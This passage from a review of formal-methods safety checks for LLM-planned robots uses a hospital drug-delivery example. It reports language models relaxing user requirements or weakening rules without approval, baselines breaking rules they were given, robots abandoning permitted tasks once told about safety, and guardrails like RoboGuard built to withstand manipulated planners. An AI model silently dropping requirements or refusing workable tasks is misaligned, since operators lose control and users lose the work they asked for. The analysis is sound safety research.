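| The drug is in a cabinet the robot may not open | misses it | misses it | detects it |

A satisfiability test can detect the last conflict too if someone writes the relevant facts as formulas. ¬taken W opens means the drug stays in the cabinet unless the robot opens it, and ¬delivered W taken means the robot can't deliver a drug it hasn't taken. Adding both makes the requirements unsatisfiable. But if a nurse can open the cabinet, the first formula is false and the task may be feasible.

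A failed search doesn't always prove that a task is impossible. In their 2026 review, Tumova and colleagues note that the model or its assumptions may be too conservative, or that the search method may miss plans that exist. If the search reaches a time limit, the robot should report that it found no plan rather than that the task is impossible.

### Finding the requirements that conflict

A user who only learns that a task is impossible doesn't know what to change. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presented one of the first systems to address this problem for commands in ordinary English. If a task is possible, the system produces a controller that is guaranteed to carry it out. If not, the user can interact with the robot to find a succinct cause of the failure and then get the controller they wanted. The paper's examples involve a robot assistant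 in a hospital.

One way to define the cause of a conflict is as a minimal conflicting set, a group of requirements that no plan can satisfy together but that becomes satisfiable if any one of them is removed. A simple program can find one by removing each requirement in turn and searching for a plan.

| Requirement removed | Is there a plan without it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the cabinet | yes | put it back |
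| Do not enter the ward before a nurse has signed in | no | leave it out |
| Deliver the drug | yes | put it back |
| Stay out of the kitchen | no | leave it out |
| Finish at the charging dock | no | leave it out |

The program ends with two conflicting requirements, "never open the cabinet" and "deliver the drug". It needed five searches, whereas testing every combination of requirements would take up to 32. If the task contains several separate conflicts, the program finds only one and must run again after someone resolves it.

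A user who doesn't know where the drug is may not see that these two requirements conflict. The program can treat facts from the world model like requirements, so that the report also lists "the drug is in the cabinet" and "only the robot can open the cabinet". The user may then notice that one of these facts is wrong, for instance because a nurse has moved the drug to a trolley.

### Breaking the least important requirement

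Refusal is sometimes a poor response to a conflict. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, give the example of a car behind a parked vehicle. The car has to leave its lane to get past, which is reasonable because staying in lane matters less than avoiding a collision. In their method, each formula has a reward, and the planner looks for the trace τ with the highest total:

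Rew(τ) = Σ rew(φᵢ), summed over the formulas φᵢ that τ satisfies.

This is the same as losing as little reward as possible. A brute-force program would search for a plan for each subset of the formulas, but the method of Tůmová and colleagues needs only one synthesis run.

Suppose the hospital robot's usual hallway is closed, so the only route to the ward is a visitors' corridor that robots should avoid. According to the robot's model, a nurse will sign in at nine o'clock. The hospital assigns a reward of 20 to the sign-in rule, 10 to the delivery and 4 to the corridor rule.

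| Plan | Sign-in rule (20) | Delivery (10) | Corridor rule (4) | Total reward | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the dock | kept | missed | kept | 24 | 10 |
| Use the corridor immediately | broken | done | broken | 10 | 24 |
| Wait for the nurse, then use the corridor | kept | done | broken | 30 | 4 |

The planner chooses the last plan, as most people probably would. But adding up rewards can give bad results. Suppose nobody will sign in all day and a user requests three deliveries, each worth 10. Staying at the dock still earns 24, but making all three deliveries earns 30, so the robot enters the ward without a nurse. The hospital could set the reward for the sign-in rule above the sum of all lesser rewards, but it would have to update this figure whenever users added errands. It is simpler to make the rule a hard constraint, which the planner can't break for a higher total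 reward.

Tůmová and colleagues also describe an earlier method that ranks the formulas and satisfies as many consecutive formulas as possible, starting with the highest-ranked. This protects the most important rules, but if the second formula is impossible, satisfying the third does not count.

The reward also doesn't depend on how badly the robot breaks a rule. Once the robot has used the visitors' corridor, it has lost the 4 points and can drive through it all day without losing more. The 2013 method also requires each action to have one known result, so it can't allow for a nurse who may be late. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023) addresses priorities when outcomes are uncertain.

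### Letting a language model choose what to relax

Fixed rewards can't reflect everything a particular user cares about. Two people may both ask for a parcel "by the window within five minutes", but one may care more about the time and the other about the place. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide which requirement matters more in a drone's task.

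1. A small fine-tuned language model translates the instruction into STL.
2. A solver looks for a path within the drone's speed and acceleration limits. If none exists, it returns a minimal set of numerical constraints that conflict.
3. A program traces these constraints back to the parts of the formula that produced them.
4. A language model receives the instruction, the formula and the conflicting parts. For each part, it chooses whether to relax the timing or the condition itself, such as the size of the goal area.
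5. The solver works out how much to relax it, and a program rewrites the formula for a new search.

Obstacles and no-fly zones are never among the options in step 4, so the model can't choose to relax them. It also can't decide how much a constraint is relaxed.

In an example by Ping and colleagues, a simulated drone must reach a goal within 20 seconds, but an obstacle is in the way. The drone accelerates at up to 1 metre per second squared and has a top speed of 5 metres per second, so it can cover at most 87.5 metres in 20 seconds from a standing start. The detour takes longer than that, so the formula is logically satisfiable but infeasible for this drone, like the drug delivery from the closed cabinet. The model selects the timing constraint to relax, the solver extends the deadline to 30 seconds, and the drone flies around the obstacle.

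This is the only repair Ping and colleagues show. Their test with a real drone, which had 60 seconds to search three rescue areas, needed no repair. The experiments therefore don't measure how often the model relaxes the requirement the user would have chosen. The new deadline may also not be the shortest possible, because the solver also optimizes for low control effort and a wide safety margin.

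The protection depends on which requirements count as safety rules. The system treats the deadline as negotiable and changes it without asking the operator. This is probably fine for an ordinary parcel, but if the drone carries medicine for someone with a severe allergic reaction, meeting the deadline may matter more for safety than avoiding a small no-fly zone.

### Detecting contradictions before control synthesis

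A language model sometimes writes a plan that contradicts its own specification, even when the task is possible. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for such contradictions that runs before a slower program tries to compute the machines' movements.

In one example, two trucks must drive to their destinations in parallel within 20 seconds, staying at least a metre apart. A robot arm then unloads them. The language model writes a plan that arranges the tasks in sequence or in parallel, along with STL formulas about when tasks begin and finish. Its first plan runs the driving and the unloading in parallel, but one of its formulas allows the arm to begin unloading truck 1 only after that truck has arrived.

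The checking algorithm uses only the order of events. Parallel tasks begin together and every task takes some time, so in this plan the unloading begins before the drive ends. The algorithm marks each statement about an event as true, false or unknown, combines these values according to the formula, and gets "false". The model then puts the unloading after the drive.

Dai and colleagues prove that whenever the algorithm returns "false" for a formula, every timing that the plan allows would violate it. However, the algorithm doesn't always return "false" when every timing would violate the formula. It treats positions and deadlines as unknown because the order of events doesn't determine them. The corrected plan passed the check even though both trucks would have reached the same crossing at the same moment, and only the later computation detected this. The model then sent one truck on a 37-metre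 detour, which was too long to meet the deadline at 1 metre per second. Its next plan gave each truck a 20-metre route and kept them about 7 metres apart.

The tests covered seven simulated settings with four tasks each, and Dai and colleagues ran every task five times per model.

| Model | Success with the check | Success without the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 81.4% | 78.6% |
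| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.4% | 73.6% |

GPT-5's gain is about 20 of 140 runs, but the other two gains are four runs each and could be due to chance. The version without the check also lacked a syntax check on the same formulas, so some of the benefit may come from catching malformed formulas.

In the experiment, the model also sometimes relaxed a requirement without approval. After feedback that the trucks would collide, it sometimes sent them one after the other, although the user had asked for them to drive in parallel. This plan was safe, and the control program accepted it. With GPT-5, 91.4% of runs produced a workable control sequence and 87.9% also did what the user had asked, a difference of about five runs. Dai and colleagues found these failures only by comparing the results with the original request.

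The contradiction check can't stop the model from removing a contradiction by weakening a rule, because the model may respond by changing the plan, the formulas or both. To prevent this, a hospital would have to keep its approved rules where the model can't change them.

### Refusing a task or asking for help

Yang and colleagues also ran two baselines on the three tests in which the Safety Chip safely aborted because the rules contradicted the task. GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt and Code as Policies both tried to finish the task and broke the rules, although they had been told to obey them. Three successes are weak evidence that the Safety Chip is reliable, since its true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The baselines' behaviour is more informative, because it shows that a planner given the rules may still not refuse a task that conflicts with them.

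*ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests refusal more broadly. Of its 23 simulated tasks, ten have a hazard that the robot can deal with, eight have no hazard, and five are tasks the robot should refuse, such as cutting a battery with a knife. A refusal counts only if the model explicitly decides not to pursue the goal and the scene ends in a safe state.

This definition matters because a robot can also avoid harm by failing at a harmful task. All of Qwen 7B's runs on the five harmful tasks ended safely, compared with 83% of GPT-4o's. But Qwen 7B wrote malformed actions in 34% of its runs across all the tasks, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, so some of its safe endings may have been failed attempts to carry out the harmful task.

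A robot can also stop too readily. On four tasks with manageable hazards, Zhang and colleagues added a safety instruction, for example to move the flour away before lighting a candle. The share of GPT-4o's runs that ended safely rose from 66% to 73%, but the share that were both safe and complete fell from 59% to 21%.

Asking for help worked better, but not all the models did it. In one task, a person's hand was near the fruit the robot had to cut. GPT-4o recognised the danger in all 100 runs, requested help in 88 and finished safely in 80. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 72B also recognised the danger every time but never requested help, and all their runs ended unsafely. These are old models, and current ones may request help more reliably. The simulated helper also responded immediately, unlike a busy person. GPT-4o made 168 requests in its 88 assisted runs, often when the only problem left was a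 failed movement, which the help didn't fix.

### When stopping is unsafe

An abort is harmless only if the robot has no obligations left. If someone had locked the room with the television during the ten-rule book delivery, the robot could not have gone there as required, and stopping would also have broken a rule. The three abort tests don't show whether an abort is harmless in this sense, since a robot can avoid every unsafe state and still leave an obligation unmet.

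Suppose the hospital closes the ward just after the robot has opened the cabinet. If the robot stops immediately, the drugs are exposed, so it first needs to put the drug back, close the cabinet and park away from the doors. A checker could permit a step only if a short closing routine like this would still be possible afterwards, much as Yüksel and Aksaray's backup controller did for single movements. This would also limit when the robot may do part of a task. Leaving out one of five errands is usually fine, but carrying a controlled drug halfway to the ward is worse than never taking it out.

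A robot that stops neatly can still cause harm by not acting, for example if a patient goes without a drug. The hospital could write the delivery deadline as a safety rule, such as F[0,600] delivered, with times in seconds. But if no nurse signs in within ten minutes, the robot has to break either this rule or the sign-in rule, and neither waiting nor entering is clearly safe.

### Who should set the priorities

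Different people should resolve the three conflicts in the hospital example. If two rules contradict each other, the people who wrote them should fix them before the robot starts work. If an instruction contradicts a rule, the user can change the instruction but shouldn't be able to reopen an infected ward. If the drug is in a cabinet the robot may not open, the robot can ask a nurse to open it, so nobody has to relax a requirement. A minimal conflicting set helps because it shows whose requirements are involved.

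People can inspect priorities that are set in advance, but questionable judgements can be hard to notice when they are expressed as numbers. Zhang and colleagues calculate a cost for each run, with 100 points per ordinary action, 10,000 per request for help and 10,000 if the run ends unsafely or incomplete. A robot that asks for help once and then finishes safely therefore gets the same cost as one that takes the same actions without asking and hurts someone. On tasks with hazards to people, GPT-4o completed 88% of runs safely at an average cost of 10,750, while GPT-4o mini completed 44% safely at an average cost of 5,800, so choosing a model by cost would favour the more dangerous one. Zhang and colleagues report the safety figures separately, but a planner that minimised this cost would gain little by asking for help.

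A language model can reasonably suggest which part of a user's request to relax, since it has the user's own words. If the change would cause anything more serious than a small delay, the robot should tell the user what it proposes to relax and, if waiting is safe, wait for an answer.

### Comparing the responses in a hospital

Each existing experiment tests one response to these constraints, on tasks that suit it. A fairer comparison would use the same robot, planner and rules to test every response. Hospital staff would write several hundred tasks, including contradictory rules, forbidden instructions, infeasible errands and tasks that look impossible but aren't. Some conflicts would arise partway through a task, for example after the robot has opened a cabinet. Different versions of the robot would refuse and explain why, ask what to do, follow fixed priorities, let a language model choose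 which constraints to relax, or do whatever part of the task they could.

Before the trial, staff who didn't know which version did what would decide which outcomes were acceptable for each task. The researchers would then count harmful outcomes, useful work done, minutes of staff time and requirements dropped without permission. They would also vary how long staff took to answer the robot's questions, because asking works well in a simulator where a helper replies instantly but may not on a night shift.

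A hospital could let the language model relax minor requirements without asking staff if its choices nearly always matched what staff would have approved. If they often didn't, asking staff would be worth the interruptions. If most of the harm came from robots that had stopped in the middle of a job, the hospital would gain more from better routines for closing out interrupted jobs than from a better way of ranking its rules.

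## What a verified plan is guaranteed to do

Every guarantee in this field rests on conditions that the proof doesn't establish. This is why researchers can disagree about how much a verified plan protects people near the robot and still hold compatible positions. Tumova and colleagues present formal methods as a principled way to design reliable robots, with proofs that their behaviour meets a specification. Dantas and colleagues conclude from their survey that no system yet gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks planned by a language model.

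### Five conditions and a time limit

A verified plan is guaranteed to follow the rules for as long as it lasts if the rules are complete, the formulas express them correctly, the propositions are true, the action model is right and the robot carries out the plan as written. The checker can accept a plan even when one of these conditions fails.

- The rules may be incomplete. Ravichandran and colleagues gave RoboGuard two rules for a disaster robot: don't obstruct first responders, and avoid hazardous areas. Neither explicitly forbids driving into a victim. The researchers tested these rules only against attempts to block an exit or enter a keep-out zone, which the rules do cover.
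- The formula may be wrong. In an example by Tumova and colleagues, a robot must avoid an epoxy floor, but the formula contains ¬G epoxy. This only requires the robot to be off the epoxy at some moment. The correct version is G ¬epoxy.
- A proposition may be false. In the hospital example, the robot's camera mistook the reflection of an exit sign for a nurse's sign-in.
- The action model may be wrong. A planner typically assumes that the robot holds an object once it has closed its gripper. Quartey points out that the command isn't sufficient evidence of this. If the drug slips out, the rest of the plan describes a delivery that isn't happening.
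- The robot may not carry out the plan. A skill can stop because it succeeded, ran out of time or failed. If "go to the ward" times out halfway, the robot may end up blocking a fire door that the plan never mentions.

The rules can hold even if the list of rules is incomplete, but a robot that obeys every rule on an incomplete list can still hurt someone. The checking program must also be free of relevant bugs.

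Suppose tests show that each of the last four conditions fails in at most 1% of runs. The robot then breaks a rule in at most 4% of runs, whether or not the failures are related. Without a checker, the risks from perception, the action model and execution are the same, but the planner itself may also break a rule. A checker therefore mainly replaces the planner's mistakes with mistakes in the formulas. This helps if the planner often errs and an expert has reviewed a few short formulas. It helps much less if the formulas are as unreliable as the planner.

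A wrong formula usually causes harm only if the planner also proposes the harmful step, so a checker seldom makes a plan worse. The critics are more worried about how people respond to the checker. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues warn that a checker with a wrong formula can find no violation in an unsafe plan and falsely reassure people. A hospital that trusted the result might drop other precautions. The survey is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is, because seven of the field's nine main empirical claims received its lowest certainty rating.

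Quartey makes the best case for keeping the proof. A high success rate doesn't show that a robot obeyed every constraint on a particular occasion. A proof can show whether it did within the model, and experiments show how well the model matches the world.

### What RoboGuard's theorem proves

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage of RoboGuard "will always provide a safe control plan, as determined by the safety specifications". "Safe" here means only that the plan satisfies the generated formulas. The guarantee holds for any plan the language model proposes. This helps against attackers, because manipulating the planner doesn't change which commands the automaton rejects.

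The proof relies on the guarantees of the 2013 minimum-violation method, described in the section on conflicting constraints. To apply that method, Ravichandran and colleagues call both the plan's formula and the safety formulas "definitionally finite and thus co-safe". This step is wrong under the usual reading of LTL, over infinite sequences, because a finite list of commands doesn't make a safety formula co-safe. The first example in RoboGuard's prompt, G ¬goto(region_1), is a prohibition, which no finite plan can establish under that reading.

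The mistake has little effect on finite traces. If a plan has ten commands, G ¬goto(region_1) is true exactly when none of the ten is goto(region_1), and a program can check this by reading them. RoboGuard returns a plan only if the automaton accepts it, so this half of the theorem doesn't need co-safety. However, the prohibition no longer applies once the plan ends.

RoboGuard uses a Büchi automaton, which is designed for infinite traces, and accepts the plan if the last state is accepting. This gives the right answer for a plain prohibition, but the choice of automaton matters more for a rule such as G(open(cabinet) → X close(cabinet)), which requires the robot to close the cabinet in the step after opening it. On an infinite trace, every run that never gets stuck satisfies this formula, so a correct Büchi automaton can mark all its states as accepting. A plan that ends just after the robot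 opens the cabinet would then pass, even though it breaks the rule under the strong reading of "next".

The "always" in the theorem also holds only if some plan can satisfy the safety formulas, which RoboGuard returns instead of the plan when it rejects one. If the rule-writing model has produced G ¬goto(dock) for one rule and F goto(dock) for another, no plan can satisfy both. The published algorithm does not test for such conflicts.

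Nor does the theorem cover what happens between plans. RoboGuard starts every check in the automaton's initial state. Suppose a hospital requires a robot that has been in the isolation room to visit the disinfection station before it enters the ward:

G(goto(isolation) → (¬goto(ward) W goto(disinfection)))

One plan sends the robot to the isolation room and ends there, and the next sends it straight to the ward. Each plan satisfies the formula by itself, but together they break the rule. To prevent this, the program would have to carry the automaton's state from one plan to the next, as it would when combining verified programs.

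### Commands and places

RoboGuard's propositions name commands, so goto(exit) is true at the step where the plan contains that command and false at the next. A proposition for the robot's location, such as at(exit), would stay true until the robot left. For rules against blocking or obstructing a region, the prompt recommends the formula G(goto(a) → F ¬goto(a)). If a plan sends the robot to an emergency exit and then has it inspect the door there, goto(exit) is false during the inspection, so the plan satisfies the formula while the robot is still at the exit.

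| Step | Command | goto(exit) | at(exit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goto(exit) | true | true |
| 2 | inspect(door) | false | true |

The plan satisfies the recommended formula because goto(exit) is false at the last step, even though the robot is still standing in front of the exit. If the formula used at(exit) instead, the plan would violate it.

Command propositions also leave out places along the route, as described earlier, but they do not require the program to predict anything. If the propositions named places, the program would need an action model to work out where each command leads, and the guarantee would depend on that model. Command propositions still require whoever writes the formulas to think of every command that could bring the robot to a forbidden place, while place propositions require the program to predict the robot's route correctly. The prediction seems easier to test,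 because researchers can compare it with the route the robot actually takes.

### Testing the rule, the plan and the movement

In *SENTINEL*, Zhan and colleagues test three levels separately, which helps to locate a failure. At the first level, a language model translates English safety rules into LTL, and a program tests whether each translation is logically equivalent to the researchers' formula. At the second level, the model plans tasks in VirtualHome, and a program checks the plans against the rules. At the third level, a simulator with more physical detail carries out the model's actions, and a program checks the resulting movements. The table shows the four strongest models, all from 2025. For the last four columns, the models were given the rules as LTL formulas.

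| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans that reached the goal | Plans that reached it safely | Simulated runs that reached the goal | Runs that reached it safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 45.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.1% | 85.5% | 84.6% | 52.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 87.1% | 76.3% | 52.1% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.5% | 89.5% | 88.8% | 50.1% | 3.5% |

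GPT-5 correctly translated 99.3% of the rules about the order of events, but only 36.7% of the rules that forbid a state. The large models as a group had the most difficulty with conditional prohibitions, such as not having paper nearby while the stove is on. Differences in notation could explain part of the gap. If a model writes that the computer is next to the water and the reference formula has the water next to the computer, an equivalence test treats these as two different propositions.

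At the plan level, almost every GPT-5 plan that reached its goal was also safe. Even without safety rules in the prompt, 62.4% of its plans reached the goal and 62.3% did so safely, so its low score reflects failed plans more than dangerous ones. The rules made a clearer difference for DeepSeek. Its successful plans were safe 88% of the time without them and 99% of the time with the formulas.

The percentages in the last column show how often the agents avoided hazards placed in their way. For this third level, Zhan and colleagues built 91 scenes by removing the existing hazards, recording how the agent did the task, and then placing new hazards along its path or at its destination. The two levels used different simulators and tasks, so the sharp drop in the last column doesn't measure how much safety a robot loses between planning and moving.

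The failures occurred because the language model chose a target position and a separate program computed the shortest path there without taking the safety rules into account. Putting the rules in the language model's prompt could therefore do little to prevent violations. It raised the share of DeepSeek's runs without a violation from 6.8% to 15.4%, but Claude's share went from 5.9% to 5.7%.

In one case, the plan had the robot pick up a wine bottle and then open an overhead cabinet. The sequence of actions was valid, but the robot caused a collision when it opened the cabinet while holding the bottle. Reversing the two steps might not help, because the open cabinet could then be in the way when the robot reaches for the bottle. Checking the order of actions can't determine which version is safe without the positions and shapes of the objects.

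Zhan and colleagues check the movements with computation tree logic, which can require a rule to hold on every branch of a tree of possible futures. Their tree contains only the five runs they sampled for each task, so a rule that holds on every branch has been checked only on those runs. If all five are safe, the true share of unsafe runs could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

In one of the paper's sample prompts, the task is to cook some food, and the goal includes the oven being on. One of the safety rules is G(ON(oven) → F(OFF(oven))), which means that whenever the oven is on, it must eventually be off. On an infinite trace, the robot can reach the goal and turn the oven off later. A finite plan can't end in the goal state without breaking the rule, because the oven would still be on.

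### Hazards that no rule mentions

In *SENTINEL*, a "safe" plan is one that breaks none of the researchers' rules. These rules come from a database in which people have labelled types of objects by their dangers, such as liquids, sharp objects or sophisticated electronics. One template forbids putting any liquid next to any sophisticated electronics. If a room contains four liquids and three such devices, a program can turn this template into twelve formulas. This helps avoid missing combinations, but the rules don't protect a phone that lacks the right label, or people from a kind of danger that no template covers.

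Rules about outcomes can cover more than rules about actions. If a rule forbade all collisions and a simulator could detect them, nobody would have to foresee the wine bottle and the cabinet, or a mop handle hitting a lamp. But somebody still has to specify the outcome, and the simulator has to represent it. Checking for collisions won't reveal that the robot has given a patient food containing an allergen.

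No proof can establish that a list of hazards is complete, but a hospital can estimate how many hazards are missing. Suppose two teams list hazards independently. One finds 40, the other 30, and 24 appear on both lists. If all hazards are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are missing. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to overlook the same obscure hazards.

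### A chosen success rate instead of a proof

Some researchers guarantee how often the robot succeeds. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner called HERACLEs, whose user chooses the success rate, such as 90%. The mission is an LTL formula whose propositions are errands in ordinary English, such as "deliver a bottle of water to the kitchen table". A conventional planner uses the formula's automaton to select the next errand. A language model then chooses the actions for that errand one at a time from a list, scoring each option.

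These scores aren't reliable probabilities, so Wang and colleagues calibrate them with conformal prediction, the method described earlier for labels on a robot's map. They collect sample missions, work out the correct plan for each, and record the lowest score the language model gave to any action in that plan. With 20 sample missions and a target of 90%, for example, the cut-off is the second-lowest recorded score.

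During a new mission, the robot considers every action whose score is above the cut-off. If there is only one, it performs that action. If there are several, it first uses the conventional planner to look for a different errand that would also advance the mission. If there is none, it shows the candidate actions to a person, who picks the correct one or stops the robot. For example, when the robot was told to bring a drink to a certain place, both water and Coke qualified, so it asked a person to choose.

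The calculation works because the new mission comes from the same source as the samples. If all 21 missions are ranked by their lowest scores, the new one is equally likely to take any place. The chance that it falls among the lowest two, where the cut-off could exclude a correct action, is 2/21, or about 9.5%. This holds even if the language model's scores are poor. Poor scores lower the cut-off, so more actions pass it and the robot asks for help more often.

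Wang and colleagues tested 111 simulated missions with two small language models. They compared HERACLEs with KnowNo, an earlier system that uses the same statistical method but receives the whole mission in English.

| Language model | Success without calibration or help | Target | Success with help | HERACLEs: help rate | KnowNo: help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13b | 81.3% | 90% | 93.3% | 9% | 81% |
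| Llama 2-13b | 81.3% | 95% | 97.2% | 12% | 87% |
| Llama 3-8b | 89.7% | 90% | 91% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3-8b | 89.7% | 95% | 98.1% | 24% | 71% |

Both targets were met, and temporal logic mainly reduced the number of requests for help. When the researchers described the delivery of four objects as four separate errands, the average help rate was 10%. When they combined the deliveries into one errand, it rose to 85%, because the language model had to plan all four at once.

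This guarantee holds only if the robot carries out every action without error, the person always answers correctly, every mission is possible, and the conventional planner finds a sequence of errands whenever one exists. New missions must also resemble the samples statistically, so a robot calibrated on day shifts has no guarantee at night. The percentage is an average over both the choice of sample missions and the new missions. Wang and colleagues say that a version for one fixed set of samples is possible.

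The average can also hide a serious weakness. If one mission in twenty involves a ward where nobody has signed in, a robot could fail all of those and still succeed 95% of the time. Higher targets need more sample missions with known correct plans, at least 99 for a target of 99% and at least 999 for 99.9%.

The percentage that HERACLEs guarantees is the chance of completing the mission, and a failed mission could be anything from a bottle on the wrong table to a dangerous act. A safety checker with a correct formula would block the dangerous act every time, provided that the other conditions hold. HERACLEs also accepts only co-safe formulas and excludes the operator "always", so a hospital couldn't use it to enforce a permanent ban on entering a room. The hospital could combine the two methods, using calibration to reduce the planner's mistakes and a checker to enforce the few rules it can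 state exactly.

### What a safety standard would require

A checked plan would be a small part of the evidence for certification under IEC 61508, the functional-safety standard that the Safety Chip's designers had in mind. The standard covers a system's whole life, from the first hazard analysis to retirement. That analysis comes before any rules are written, so the manufacturer has to show how it looked for hazards as well as how the robot avoids the ones it found.

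Each safety function then gets one of four integrity levels, depending on how much risk it has to reduce. For functions in frequent or continuous use, level 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and level 2 fewer than 10⁻⁶. Demonstrating level 1 with 95% confidence by testing alone would require running a robot for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. The standard therefore also sets requirements for how people design, review and change the system, and formal methods are among the many techniques it recommends at the higher levels.

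The published results for robot guardrails are hard to place on this scale. RoboGuard let through 2.3% of harmful plans in its main test. IEC 61508 has a second scale for functions needed no more than once a year, on which a failure rate between 1% and 10% per demand corresponds to level 1. A guardrail that checks plans all day doesn't qualify for that scale. If it received ten dangerous plans a year, or about one every 900 hours, and missed 2.3% of them, it would have about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, too many for level 1 on the hourly scale.

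A safety function also includes everything from the sensor to the brakes. For the sign-in rule, this includes the device that detects the sign-in, the program that evaluates it, and the mechanism that stops the robot. Engineers would have to show what happens when each part fails, define a safe state for the robot, keep the safety function sufficiently independent of the planner, and assess the effect of every change before making it. The Safety Chip's fixed, reviewed formulas could fit into this process. RoboGuard would be much harder to certify because nobody approves its formulas before they take effect.

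IEC 61508 deals mainly with malfunctions, but the robot that mistakes a reflection for a sign-in may have no broken parts. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses this kind of hazard, where a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. It calls for a search for the conditions that trigger such failures, including conditions nobody has identified yet.

For its most serious hazards, a hospital could use simpler devices that don't depend on the plan. A lock could keep the ward door closed to the robot until a nurse signs in, and a certified laser scanner could stop the motors when a person is too close. The plan checker would then prevent futile trips to a locked door. It would also enforce rules that locks and scanners can't, such as closing the drug cabinet before leaving for the ward.
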